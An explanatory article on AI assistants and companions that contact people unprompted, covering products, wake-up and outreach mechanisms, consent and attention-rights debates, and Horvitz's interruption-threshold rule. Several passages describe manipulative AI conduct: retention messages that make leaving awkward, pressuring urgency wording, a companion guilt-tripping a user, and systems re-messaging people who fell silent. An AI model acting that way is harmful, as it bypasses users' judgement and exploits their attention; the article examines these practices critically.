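# Autonomy and manipulation when AI systems contact people first

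## How AI systems come to contact people first

AI-initiated contact is a message, call or notification that an artificial intelligence system sends to a person who did not request that particular message. For most of their history, chatbots only replied to messages from users. Since 2025, large developers have released assistants that read a user's email in the background and write to the user when they find something, and hobbyists have built companion characters that send a greeting after a day without messages.

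Most contact that AI systems initiate comes from proactive assistants and companions. A proactive assistant looks for chances to help and brings them up before its user asks. A companion is an AI system that a developer offers, or a user sets up, as a friend, partner or character, and that people use mainly for the relationship. The two are often built alike. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants, and found the same mechanisms for memory, timed wake-ups and outreach in both groups. The developers used these mechanisms for different purposes.

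### Four kinds of contact

The mildest case is a reminder that the user scheduled, such as one about the rent on the first of each month. The user picked the subject and the time, so this hardly counts as AI-initiated. A looser request leaves more of the content to the AI. In its help page for *ChatGPT Pulse*, a discontinued feature, OpenAI suggests that users ask for daily recommendations based on their past chats and emails. A person who does that has asked for a briefing without knowing what will be in it.

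When an AI system sends a user an unrequested message, the system chooses the occasion. The user has signed up for the product and perhaps connected an email account, but never asked to hear about that particular subject. In an example from OpenAI, one of its assistants, which the company calls dots, notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and checks the shop's price-match policy. A "thinking of you" message from an AI companion is also unrequested, though it isn't part of any task.

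Some messages are designed to keep a user from leaving or to bring one back. A chatbot might answer a goodbye with a question that makes it awkward to go, or write after three days of silence to prompt a visit. Feng and colleagues cite earlier research that documented conversational designs that discourage users from leaving. Such messages can't always be identified by their wording alone. "How have you been?" after a week's absence could be a greeting or a retention device, and the recipient usually cannot tell which the developer intended.

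Lastly, an agent may approach someone who is not a user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant that can negotiate on its owner's behalf, which means it deals with someone else. One woman interviewed by Feng and colleagues spent considerable effort connecting an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals by itself. The people these agents contact have not installed them and have no settings page to switch them off, so whether agents may approach them at all is a separate question.

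### How a message comes about

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text only when other software gives it an input, and then it stops. Contact that looks spontaneous therefore always begins in ordinary code. In an example from OpenAI, a dot notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. Suppose the provider raises the monthly charge from $60 to $75 and announces this in an email that the customer never opens. The details of each step are best known from open-source projects, because outsiders cannot inspect the code of most commercial assistants. Feng and colleagues left those assistants out of their study for the same reason.

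Something has to wake the model before it can contact a user. Often this is a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the model without a message from the user so that it can decide whether to act. Anthropic's assistant Claude Duet checks connected accounts every few hours. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes the company's explanation that constant checking would use up the customer's plan. The open-source companion add-on dylan-heartbeat wakes its model after the user has been silent for a set period. An event, such as a parcel shipping or a price dropping, can also wake the model. In the billing case, if the provider's email arrives at ten and the heartbeat fires at one, a model woken only by the heartbeat would see the email three hours late.

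The program then gathers material for the model to read. Dots can use email and calendars that the user has connected from Google, Microsoft or iCloud, as well as financial information the user chooses to share. The model finds the provider's email and last month's bill, and detects that the figures differ. It also receives whatever the system has stored about this customer, which depends on the system's design. GAIA, an open-source assistant, treats the user's own statements as evidence and excludes the assistant's claims, so that guesses are not stored as facts. The companion app Miru stores impressions that its model forms from the conversation. If the customer once mentioned wanting to spend less, a system like GAIA would have that remark on file, while one like Miru might have a note that she is anxious about money, which she never said.

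The system must then decide whether to speak. Sentient, another open-source assistant, has a model consider whether the moment is right for each suggestion, whether the matter ranks high for this user, and what the system has already suggested. Separate code then holds the notification back during quiet hours. By contrast, in dylan-heartbeat the model must output an explicit marker to stay silent, and anything else it produces goes to the user's phone without review. Anthropic has described a stricter test for Claude Tag, its assistant for group channels on the workplace messaging service Slack. According to *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, the company grades the assistant's choices on how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better suited to respond, and the right choice on most messages in most channels is to say nothing.

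Fifteen dollars a month probably passes such a test, but it is less clear that it passes at one in the afternoon, when the customer's calendar shows a meeting until three. These judgements do go wrong. Anthropic has acknowledged that Duet can misjudge urgency, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

If the model is to speak, it writes the message. A plain version gives the old and new prices, mentions a cheaper plan and offers to start the switch. But the model could also use the same facts to write "you are losing money every day you wait", and nothing in the mechanism described so far prevents this. The message may also be a request for approval, since OpenAI has its dots check with the user before important actions.

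The channel an AI system uses affects how readily people notice its messages. A card inside an app waits until the user opens the app, whereas a text message lights up the phone and appears among messages from friends and family. Users can reach a dot in ChatGPT or Slack, and eligible subscribers can also text with one. Muse works in its own app or in WhatsApp. When Google's assistant Gemini gained the ability to text people first, Sood (2026), in *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration for delivery updates, price alerts*, counted it an advantage that the alerts arrive in an app people probably check several times a day. This helps people notice an alert about a bill, but it would also get a less welcome message noticed.

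The system then has to interpret the user's reply, or the lack of one. "Maybe later" is harder to interpret than "yes". In the open-source assistant Leon, a model first judges whether the reply counts as a refusal. If it does, Leon makes similar suggestions less often and waits longer between them. Feng and colleagues observe that the model could misread a hesitant answer in either direction. The companion N.E.K.O simply waits longer before it next invites the user to play a game. Miru adds the user's responses to earlier outreach to its records of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows those records to the user.

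Silence is even harder to interpret. The assistants in the study mostly treat a user's absence as a good time to tidy up stored data. Miru's model is prompted to read silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, and the app treats an unanswered message as a reason to send a light greeting. If the customer saw the alert, decided that $15 was not worth an argument with her provider and put the phone away, the first design would leave the matter closed, while a design like Miru's would treat her silence as a reason to message her again.

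### From a bug to a product

When ChatGPT first appeared to message people unprompted, OpenAI treated it as a fault. Cubbins, a technology journalist, recalls a viral 2024 post in which ChatGPT seemed to have started a conversation. OpenAI told the news site Futurism that ChatGPT had been trying to answer a message that failed to send and showed up blank. Similar screenshots circulated in December 2025, including one in which ChatGPT told the user that it "cannot initiate contact", directly below a chat it had apparently started. Cubbins again thought a bug was the most likely explanation, but by then ChatGPT had features that contacted users by design, so he also had to consider whether the messages were intentional.

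The main example was Pulse. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, published on 25 September 2025, opened by announcing that ChatGPT "can start the conversation". Each night Pulse did research based on a user's ChatGPT memory, chat history and feedback, and the next morning it delivered the results as visual cards. It could read Gmail and Google Calendar only if the user turned that on. The preview went to Pro subscribers on mobile phones, who paid $200 a month according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Knows What You Need Before You Ask*. OpenAI later announced that it was retiring Pulse and pointed users to scheduled tasks, saying that proactive features work best when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer. Meta also tested chatbots in 2025 that followed up with users after a conversation.

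Meta's Muse reached more people than either earlier step. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, ABC News reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse makes suggestions unprompted and can act on details that a person mentioned once. In Meta's example, it turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. It also keeps working after users close the app and gets back to them when something changes. Muse is available in the United States and free for most uses. The market research firm Sensor Tower, cited by The Indian Express, estimated that it was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks.

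OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September, at first for Pro and Business Premium subscribers in eligible markets, with a beta for enterprises. It has since extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, including the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and switched them on by default for enterprise customers. A dot may flag a subscription price increase or a calendar clash without being asked. It also does background research through connected apps when it has no assigned task. The Indian Express reports that in this mode it can read but cannot send messages or change anything, one of several safety limits OpenAI describes.

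Claude Duet followed on 21 October as a research preview, with a waitlist for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Duet sends a brief each morning, and Anthropic promises that it otherwise writes only when something needs attention. Users can set how often it writes and about what. Anthropic has since extended the waitlist to India and opened a public beta for its Team plans, according to People Matters' *Anthropic brings Claude Duet AI agent app to India*.

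In the autumn, Google made Gemini Tasks available to free users in the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. By late November, a test version of Google Messages let Gemini text people about price drops, deliveries and subscription renewals, and send them a daily briefing. That integration works only in the United States, and users must first enable Tasks.

### Why companies want to write first

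The makers say their systems contact people first because people do not know what to ask. Fidji Simo, then head of applications at OpenAI, argued in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that chat still requires a person to give specific instructions and to understand what AI can do. The Pulse announcement describes the same problem with a tool that always leaves the next step to the user. The internet bill is a good example. The customer could have asked an assistant to compare her bills at any time, but she had no reason to ask because she did not suspect that the price had changed.

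In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler explains the commercial reasons for an assistant to contact users first. He says new users face a "blank page", try one thing a friend recommended, and are then left with little more than a demo. Prompts from the assistant get them started and, he stresses, keep them using it. He credits the startup Instinct with seeing this early, since its assistant messaged users from the outset to tell them what it could do. Such messages help users discover a service but also help the service retain them, and it may be impossible to tell which effect is greater.

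Journalists noticed the second effect in Pulse at once. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) described its five to ten daily cards as "possibly an excuse to begin a conversation with the chatbot", and Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* called it a new feed to scroll. Shao's *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (2026) described a race to secure a place in users' daily routines. OpenAI had already said that Pulse was not there to keep people scrolling, and each morning's set of cards came to an end. The cards also disappeared after a day unless the user saved them or asked a follow-up question. This design limits scrolling, but it also gives people a reason to look every morning.

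These are outside readings of product launches, and they do not prove what any company intended. Companies also have reasons to limit unprompted contact. Every inbox check uses computing power, and Siegler warns that an assistant that pesters people, or seems creepy about what it knows, will push them to turn it off. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) mentions Clippy, the animated paperclip notorious for its unwanted offers of help. The risk of annoying people is only a partial safeguard, however, because a message can be very effective at bringing someone back without annoying them.

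### What is at stake in a message

Arguments about AI systems contacting people first often use four concepts. A person has autonomy when they govern their choices by reasons and values they accept as their own. Attention capture is causing someone to notice and attend to something, by any means and for any purpose, as a fire alarm or a buzzing phone does. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or misusing a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about exactly what makes influence manipulative. Deception is causing or trying to cause a false belief, and a true but misleading statement can count as deception.

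An alert about the bill that gives the two prices captures the customer's attention without deceiving or manipulating her, and it leaves her better able to run her own affairs. A message that falsely claims a cheaper plan expires tonight deceives her. A companion that tells her how lonely it was while she ignored its messages about the bill might be manipulating her, depending on the account of manipulation, even if we don't know whether a companion can be lonely.

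Even if the message is honest and plain, people disagree about whether the system should have sent it. Some hold that contact needs permission in advance, so what matters is whether the customer agreed to hear about her bills. Others consider whether the message is worth the interruption, and would compare $15 a month with a disturbed afternoon. A third group sees reaching out as part of a relationship and thinks both tests leave something out, because friends write to each other without asking permission or weighing the benefit, and people who live with AI companions may want the same.

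## The view that contact needs permission in advance

People who hold this view think an AI system should have a person's consent before it writes to her, because a message can interrupt her before she has a chance to refuse it. She directs some of her attention on purpose, as when she reads a report, but a buzzing phone can draw it away without any decision on her part. By the time she can ask herself whether she wanted the message, she has already noticed it and lost her place. Turning off notifications at that point only prevents later interruptions.

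Caputo (2025), in *"Quiet" Enjoyment*, finds similar reasoning in American court decisions about noise. He separates the stimulus that attracts attention, such as a blaring loudspeaker, from the speech that follows. He argues that courts have protected people against the stimulus because it takes their attention before they can agree. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on "loud and raucous" sound trucks. The trucks carried political messages, but they drove through residential streets and reached people inside their homes.

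In 1951 a federal appeals court came close to adopting this view. Streetcars and buses in Washington played radio programmes over loudspeakers, and passengers who wanted to read or talk could not turn them off. The court held that this forced listening destroyed the passengers' "freedom of attention", which it counted as part of their liberty. The Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later. It treated the complaint as one about privacy, weighed that privacy against the needs of others, and let the broadcasts continue. Caputo regards this as a missed opportunity because none of the justices' opinions discussed attention.

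### What an unwanted message takes

The law professor Tim Wu describes attention as a limited resource that companies trade. In *Blind Spot*, Wu (2019) calls firms such as Facebook and Google attention brokers, because they attract people's attention with something free and resell it to advertisers. He told the Shorenstein Center that they resell "some access to your mind". He thinks consumer protection authorities have "no good paradigm" for advertising that intrudes on people without their consent. He wants the law to protect captive audiences from what he calls attentional theft.

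Critics of advertising usually speak of attention theft when someone takes a person's attention without consent and gives nothing in return, typically with a screen that plays adverts to drivers at a petrol pump. The charge is harder to bring against an AI assistant, because its users installed it, they get a service from it, and most of them can switch it off. An alert about a higher internet bill is hardly theft, since it takes a few seconds to read and may save the customer $15 a month. A message sent only to bring the customer back to the app is much closer to theft.

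Even a well-meaning sender has little incentive to hold back. *Marketing Privacy* (2003) points out that telemarketers do not compensate people for the hassle of an interruption, so they do not bear the full burden of their calls. The same is true of a company whose AI assistant sends too many messages. If the recipient bears the burden of an interruption, there is a case for letting them decide whether to allow it.

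Williams (2018), in *Stand out of our Light*, is concerned with losses larger than a few seconds. He distinguishes between distraction from a task and design that works against a person's higher goals and values over time. The privacy association IAPP, in its *Book Review*, quotes his description of what people give up by paying attention: "all the things you could have attended to, but didn't". On this account, an assistant could send its user twenty useful alerts a day and still keep her from the book she wants to write. This is also a problem for the view that permission is enough, because she might have agreed to all twenty.

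### A right to attention

Several writers have argued that people have a right to their own attention. Tran (2016), in *The Right to Attention*, treats attention as a person's property and part of their dignity, and proposes that American legislatures or courts recognise a right to it. This would be a bundle of rights, including the rights to refuse demands for attention, to be left alone, and not to receive spam or unwanted advertising. Puri (2021), in *The Right to Attentional Privacy*, defends a narrower right, arguing that people need control of their attention to be autonomous.

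Chomanski (2022), in *Mental Integrity in the Attention Economy*, derives the right from a more familiar one, the right against significant interference with one's body without one's consent. Whatever justifies that right, he argues, also justifies a right against such interference with the mind. If the reason is that people should control their own lives, for instance, then brainwashing someone is as much a violation as pushing them onto a railway track. Because perceiving, remembering and acting all depend on attention, protecting the mind requires protecting attention.

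The resulting right allows a person to direct her attention as she pleases and gives others a duty not to interfere. Consent matters so much on the permission view because it lets her release others from that duty, making acceptable an interruption that would otherwise wrong her.

Chomanski's argument doesn't show that every message needs permission, but it makes a much stronger case for requiring permission for persistent contact. The right covers only significant interference. He doubts that anyone can state an exact threshold, but he lists signs that a distraction is too small to count: it is brief, rare, harmless or easy to avoid, or the person doesn't much mind it. A single alert about a bill shows nearly all of these signs, unlike a companion that writes every few hours to someone who has stopped answering. Chomanski takes no position on whether digital businesses routinely violate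 the right.

Others doubt that such rights are needed. Rainey (2023), in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, argues that new human rights are the wrong way to protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished a claim, which places a duty on someone else, from a privilege, which means only that a person does no wrong by acting as she likes. Rainey writes about the mind in general, but the same distinction applies to contact from AI systems. If people have only a privilege over their attention, the customer may ignore her assistant, but its maker has no duty to her to stop it from contacting her.

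Defenders of prior permission can accept much of this. Students sitting an exam can expect quiet from others, and towns restrict noise at night, but neither rule depends on a new human right. Similarly, an AI company could owe its users restraint because it sold them a product for certain purposes and promised to stay within them. This basis is more modest, and it limits the duty to people who have some dealings with the company.

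### The householder and the mailbox

In 1967 the United States Congress passed the law at issue in the Supreme Court's *Rowan v. Post Office Dept* (1970). It let a person who had received an advertisement he considered sexually provocative ask the Post Office to order the sender to take his name off its mailing lists and stop all future mailings. He made that judgment "in his sole discretion", so the sender could not defeat the order by showing that the advertisement was respectable.

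A group of mail-order businesses argued that the law was unconstitutional, but the Court ruled against them. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department*, the Court conceded that the law impeded the flow of ideas but gave more weight to people's right to be let alone in their homes. An article from the reference publisher Salem Press summarises the holding as saying that a mailer's right to communicate ends at the mailbox of an uninterested addressee, and applies the same reasoning to email.

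*Rowan* is a weaker precedent for the permission view than it first appears. The householder could act only after an advertisement had arrived, so the law let him refuse further mail but did not require senders to ask him first. Someone who thinks an off switch is enough could cite the case just as fairly.

A householder who refused a sender's mail didn't have to persuade anyone that his objection was reasonable. The order also bound the sender's "agents or assigns", so a business couldn't evade it by mailing through someone else. A comparable rule for AI systems would let a user stop contact without explaining why, and would bar a company she had refused in its app from reaching her by text message instead.

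### Neighbours and warnings

The most obvious objection is that people address each other without permission all the time, and mostly do no wrong. A neighbour who interrupts someone's dinner to say that the car's headlights are on has a good reason. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), which Caputo discusses, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on ringing doorbells to distribute literature, partly because householders could put up a warning to keep callers away. In a later case about religious solicitors at a state fair, Justice Brennan wrote that fairgoers could say no and walk away, and that they had "no general right to be free from being approached".

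These cases concern what a government may forbid. Caputo suggests that speakers, especially political ones, may need some access to people who would rather not listen. An unpopular minority could hardly persuade anyone if it had to wait for an invitation. But a price alert isn't political speech, and an AI company doesn't silence anyone by asking its users for permission before messaging them.

The neighbour also has to leave his own dinner to ring the bell, and he will probably do it once, whereas an AI system can message a million people at the same moment and try again the next day. So a defender of prior permission can use Chomanski's standard to excuse the neighbour's visit as a brief and rare interruption without excusing automated contact on that scale.

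Warnings are harder to deal with. If the customer's assistant finds a safety recall for her car's brakes, a rule requiring permission would seem to stop it from telling her just when she would most want to know. Chomanski allows for such cases because he thinks other considerations can override the right to attention. His example is paramedics who arrive at a park with sirens and flashing lights to treat an injured person. They interfere significantly with the attention of someone reading there, without asking, but they do nothing wrong.

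An exception for emergencies doesn't help with the internet bill, since a $15 monthly increase isn't an emergency. The customer also can't be expected to request an alert about an increase she doesn't suspect. The best reply for the permission view is that she can agree to a category of alerts without foreseeing what will fall into it. Someone who says "tell me if any of my regular bills goes up" has consented, in the ordinary sense, to hear about the internet bill, even if she was thinking of electricity.

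Asking for permission is also a form of contact. Caputo notes that a listener cannot know whether she is willing to hear something until she has attended to it, and the same goes for a request for permission. Someone who receives the message "May I send you messages?" has to read it before she can refuse. An assistant can mostly avoid this problem by asking while the user has the app open, when she has chosen to give it her attention, but an agent that approaches strangers has no such opportunity.

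The argument from involuntary attention applies strongly to a text message or a phone call, but it gives little reason to require permission for a card that people see only when they open an app.

### What a tap at set-up covers

Most assistants get consent at set-up, when the user taps a button to turn on proactive messages. An assistant that writes three times a day will send its thousandth message within a year. Whether the user's original consent covers that message depends largely on what she could have expected when she gave it.

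Products of this kind also change after people sign up. OpenAI has said that its dots will soon have their own email addresses, and that it is working on letting them raise issues during meetings while people are still talking. A user who turned on a dot in September, expecting notifications about her calendar, did not agree to have it speak up in her meetings or do whatever else it is later changed to do.

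Tran argues that consent is hollow if the person giving it never attended to what she was agreeing to, which counts against treating a tap on an unread screen as consent. But his bundle of rights also includes a right to waive understanding of an agreement and to consent without being informed. A user may therefore agree without learning the details, provided she knows that she is choosing to do so. Caputo is more sceptical of digital consent in practice. He observes that judges often defer to long contracts that users are supposed to have read, and thinks it plausible that the companies' greater knowledge and the addictive nature of their services prevent true consent.

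Asking for permission more often has drawbacks. European data protection law led websites to show pop-ups asking visitors to accept tracking cookies, and according to Caputo these have mainly caused frustration and fatigue. Each extra request also takes up some of the attention that asking permission is meant to protect.

Developers therefore have good reason to let one permission cover several cases, but someone then has to decide which ones. OpenAI reports that its dots have become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". That statement is mainly about actions, and few users would want to approve the same thing twice. But the assistant itself judges whether a new case is the same thing. If it treats a remark about saving money as permission to report every discount it finds, the user may never learn why it interpreted her remark that way.

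### When an employer switches the assistant on

It is even less clear who has consented when an employer supplies the assistant. OpenAI turns dots on by default in workspaces on its Enterprise plan, with no additional charge until 14 January 2027, so that companies can evaluate them. An administrator who leaves the setting alone may have accepted the product on the company's behalf, but the employees have done nothing. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a dot will write to employees who have never opened it. Employees can still decide for themselves if the dot waits for them to start, but not if it writes first.

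An employer has some authority over what its staff attend to. Chomanski gives the examples of a bus driver, who must watch the road, and a kindergarten teacher, who must watch the children. He also describes a basketball player taking a free throw while a hostile crowd boos. The player has no grounds for complaint, because such distraction is a known part of the professional game and he accepted it when he took the job.

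By the same reasoning, a sales manager can hardly object to an alert about a client who has gone quiet. But people who were hired before their company had such an assistant never agreed to a general practice of hearing from one. The employer's authority also covers only their work, not a message at nine in the evening or friendly questions about how they are feeling. Asking the staff to agree may not solve the problem, since an employee might say yes for fear of seeming uncooperative. It would be more candid for the employer to say that the alerts are required, defend them as necessary for the job, and keep all other messages off until each employee turns them on.

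### The terms of a standing permission

A standing permission is consent that a person gives once and that covers later messages of a stated kind until she withdraws it. To be valid on this view, it has to tell her enough to foresee what she will receive. Suppose the customer with the internet bill had agreed to these terms:

- **Purpose:** to tell her when a regular household bill rises by more than $5 a month.
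- **Sender:** her assistant, acting for her and not for the internet provider or an advertiser.
- **Channel:** a notification from the app, with no texts or calls.
- **Frequency:** one message for each increase.
- **Expiry:** after twelve months, unless she renews it.
- **Withdrawal:** at any time, by replying "stop" or changing a setting, with no reason required.

The rise from $60 to $75 falls within the stated purpose, so the assistant may tell her about it once, even though she did not know it was coming. If she reads the alert and does nothing, the limit on frequency rules out a reminder two days later. A rival provider could not pay to have its offer included, because she agreed to hear from an assistant acting for her. The assistant would need separate permission to tell her that her television now costs $300 less, even if she would welcome the news.

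Time limits protect her in a different way. People forget what they agreed to, and a permission that suited her when money was tight may only annoy her after a pay rise. If it expires, the assistant can ask whether to renew it when she next opens the app. Without an expiry date, she would have to notice the annoyance, remember that she had given permission and find the right setting.

The terms could be stricter or looser. A user who enjoys surprises might permit "anything you think I'd like to know" for a trial month. The broader the purpose, the less she can foresee what she will be sent, and the more her consent depends on the permission expiring soon and being easy to withdraw. Whether the software keeps to the terms and whether the law requires them are separate questions.

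Even carefully worded permission leaves some decisions to the assistant. If a customer agrees to alerts about her bills and says nothing about meetings, her permission covers an alert during one. Most people would still think it better to wait until the meeting ends, and to explain why, they would have to weigh the value of the news against the disruption of interrupting her.

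## The view that contact is right when it is worth the interruption

On this view, an AI system may write to someone when the message is likely to do her more good than the interruption does harm. The same comparison determines when to write, so a recall of her car's brakes can justify interrupting a meeting, but a $15 rise in her internet bill cannot.

Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, first stated the view in full in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. A recent survey, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), still treats the central problem of proactive service as deciding, under uncertainty, when a system should take the initiative, and it calls for evidence that doing so is more valuable than waiting.

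### Horvitz's rule

Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

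To decide whether a system should act, Horvitz compares four outcomes. The user either has the goal in question or doesn't, and the system either acts or leaves her alone. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for her. Let B be the gain from acting when she wants help, which is the utility of helping her minus the utility of leaving her without help. Let C be the loss from acting when she does not want help, which is the utility of leaving her in peace minus the utility of bothering her.

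If p is the probability that she wants help, acting brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Acting is better than doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (B + C) > C, so the system should act when p is greater than

p* = C / (B + C)

Suppose an alert benefits the customer by 10 if she wants it and harms her by 2 if she doesn't. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative. The threshold p* is 2/12, or about 0.17, which means she would put up with five alerts she doesn't want for each one she does.

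An unwanted alert does more damage during a meeting. If this raises C to 6, the threshold rises to 6/16, or 0.375, so an alert with a 0.3 chance of interesting her should reach her at her desk but not in the meeting. Horvitz likewise says that the system must be more confident before it acts when the user is more deeply focused on another task. The threshold falls when she is in a hurry, because going without help then hurts her more.

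LookOut was designed to detect a goal the user already had. The customer with the internet bill has no such goal, so in her case p has to be the probability that she would be glad to have been told. This is harder to estimate because nothing she is currently doing would reveal it.

### Repeated messages and questions

The rule can also limit how often a system writes. Suppose C starts at 2 each morning and grows by 0.1 with each message that day, because each interruption is a little more irritating than the last. Each message has a 0.2 chance of being one she wants, and B stays at 10.

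| Message that day | C | Threshold p* | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 | 0.167 | 0.40 |
| 2nd | 2.1 | 0.174 | 0.32 |
| 3rd | 2.2 | 0.180 | 0.24 |
| 4th | 2.3 | 0.187 | 0.16 |
| 5th | 2.4 | 0.194 | 0.08 |
| 6th | 2.5 | 0.200 | 0.00 |
| 7th | 2.6 | 0.206 | −0.08 |

The sixth message breaks even, and the assistant should not send the seventh. A fixed limit of six messages a day would have the same result here, but it would also block a brake recall that came seventh. If hearing about the recall is worth 100 to her, the threshold for that message is only about 0.025, so the assistant should send it.

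An assistant that can ask the user, as well as act or do nothing, needs two thresholds instead of one. Suppose it has found a user a cheaper internet plan. Compared with doing nothing, switching her to the plan is worth 10 if she wants the switch and −20 if she doesn't. Asking first is worth 8 if she wants the switch, because it takes up some of her time, and −1 if she doesn't. The assistant should do nothing if the chance that she wants to switch is below about 0.11, ask if it is between 0.11 and about 0.90, and switch her without asking only if it is higher. If the developer adds an approval gate, a check that stops an action until the user confirms it, the assistant can't switch her without asking, however confident it is.

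### Telling her now or telling her later

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel extend this reasoning to notifications in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013, originally from 1999). They measure the value of an alert by the loss it prevents, compared with letting the user find the information when she would next have looked. They then subtract the expected harm of interrupting her, which depends on what she is probably doing. Their system infers her activity from signs such as her calendar, the sounds in her office and the software she is using.

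If her calendar shows a meeting but there is a 0.2 chance it has been cancelled, the expected value of C is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2. With B at 10, the threshold is then about 0.34, a little lower than if she were certainly in the meeting.

The bill shows why it matters to compare an immediate alert with a later one. An extra $15 a month is about 50 cents a day, so holding the alert from one o'clock until three costs her roughly four cents. If she would otherwise never open the provider's email, the alert could save her $180 over a year, but an alert at three would save her almost as much. An assistant that compared an immediate alert with never telling her would overestimate the value of interrupting the meeting. The brake recall is different because she might drive somewhere before three.

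Horvitz and colleagues also consider combining several messages into one alert. A longer alert takes more effort to read, but it interrupts the recipient only once. This is a good argument for a daily brief like those several assistants now send, at least for news that loses little value overnight. The benefit can be smaller than it looks, however. They point out that related messages may repeat the same information, so adding up their separate values would count some of it twice.

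### How current systems estimate the numbers

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan et al., 2026) uses a rule closely related to Horvitz's. Its system estimates n, the probability that the user needs help, and the probability that she would accept an offer of help. It speaks when the probability of acceptance reaches F / (F + n × M), where F is the penalty for a false alarm and M the penalty for missing a chance to help. With F at 2 and M at 10, the threshold is 0.17 if she certainly needs help, but 0.67 if there is only a 0.1 chance that she does.

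The researchers tested PRISM on 233 sequences of user activity from coding, writing and daily life. About 23% of its suggestions were false alarms, compared with 52% for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o. The small model that PRISM was built from already had a false-alarm rate of 27%, but it missed about a quarter of the chances to help, whereas PRISM missed about 1%. A panel of three language models judged which suggestions were correct. It agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of events, so it was a reasonable but imperfect substitute for them.

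When Fu and colleagues tested thresholds without the rest of the system, a fixed threshold of 0.5 produced fewer false alarms than two thresholds calculated from costs, and also caught more of the occasions for help. They link this to badly calibrated estimates of need. In a well-calibrated system, for example, the user wants help in about a fifth of the moments to which the system assigns a probability of 0.2. If the probabilities are wrong, even a correct formula can lead to bad decisions about when to interrupt.

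*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) describes a correction for overconfident estimates, which for the system in the paper lowers a raw probability of 0.95 to about 0.71. The system also uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, which assumes that Horvitz's B and C are equal, meaning that an unwanted message does as much harm as a wanted one does good. Choosing the best threshold on the test data improved the system's score by at most 1.5 points, but that score combines missed and mistaken suggestions and doesn't include the harm an interruption does to the user.

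Preferences differ from person to person, and a new assistant has no history to learn them from. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with simulated people in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*. They took 1,000 invented profiles that reflected American census statistics, had a language model generate a week of activities for each, and recorded how each simulated person reacted to an assistant's suggestions. They used the roughly 100,000 resulting examples to train a small model that can run on a phone. The model then adapts to its user based on their ratings, comments and refusals.

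Xuan and colleagues score timing as the share of moments at which the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated user found acceptable. Someone cooking, for instance, may accept an interruption while washing her hands but not while cutting ingredients. The untrained model scored 0.14, and the trained model with individual adaptation scored 0.875. But GPT-4.1 played the users in that test and had also helped generate the training data. When other models played the users, the score fell to 0.404 with one and 0.546 with another. Xuan and colleagues therefore treat the simulations as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of the benefit to real people.

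They also showed 34 people storyboards of everyday situations with pairs of possible responses. The participants preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. This is modest evidence that people notice better timing and tone, though the participants were judging imagined situations and were not interrupted themselves.

*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that plans messages ahead but reconsiders each one against the latest conversation before sending it. In Yang's example, a user mentions an interview the next day, and the assistant plans to wish her luck in the morning. If she then says the interview is off, an ordinary timer would still send the message. For a follow-up hours or days away, Yang's system stores only a time to decide again and doesn't write the message in advance.

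The language model proposes what to send, and separate code checks whether contact is allowed. Quiet hours and rate limits come from an outside policy, so the system doesn't estimate them. Yang supports the design with a formal model, a working prototype and one example dialogue. This evidence shows that software can keep a plan open to revision, but not whether its users would feel less disturbed.

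### Accepted suggestions and real benefit

Systems that learn from their users need some sign that a message was worth sending, and the easiest one to record is that the user accepted the suggestion. But people accept suggestions that don't help them. A customer might agree to a cheaper internet plan because she is tired and wants the conversation to end, then find it too slow for her work.

She might also benefit from a message she ignores. If she reads the alert about her bill and chooses to do nothing, she is better informed, yet the assistant may record a failure. Xuan and colleagues count an ignored suggestion as evidence against it. They admit that silence could also mean the user was distracted or saw no urgency, and they call their method a practical approximation. The assistant also gets no reaction to the messages it holds back, so it can't easily learn that she would have welcomed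 one.

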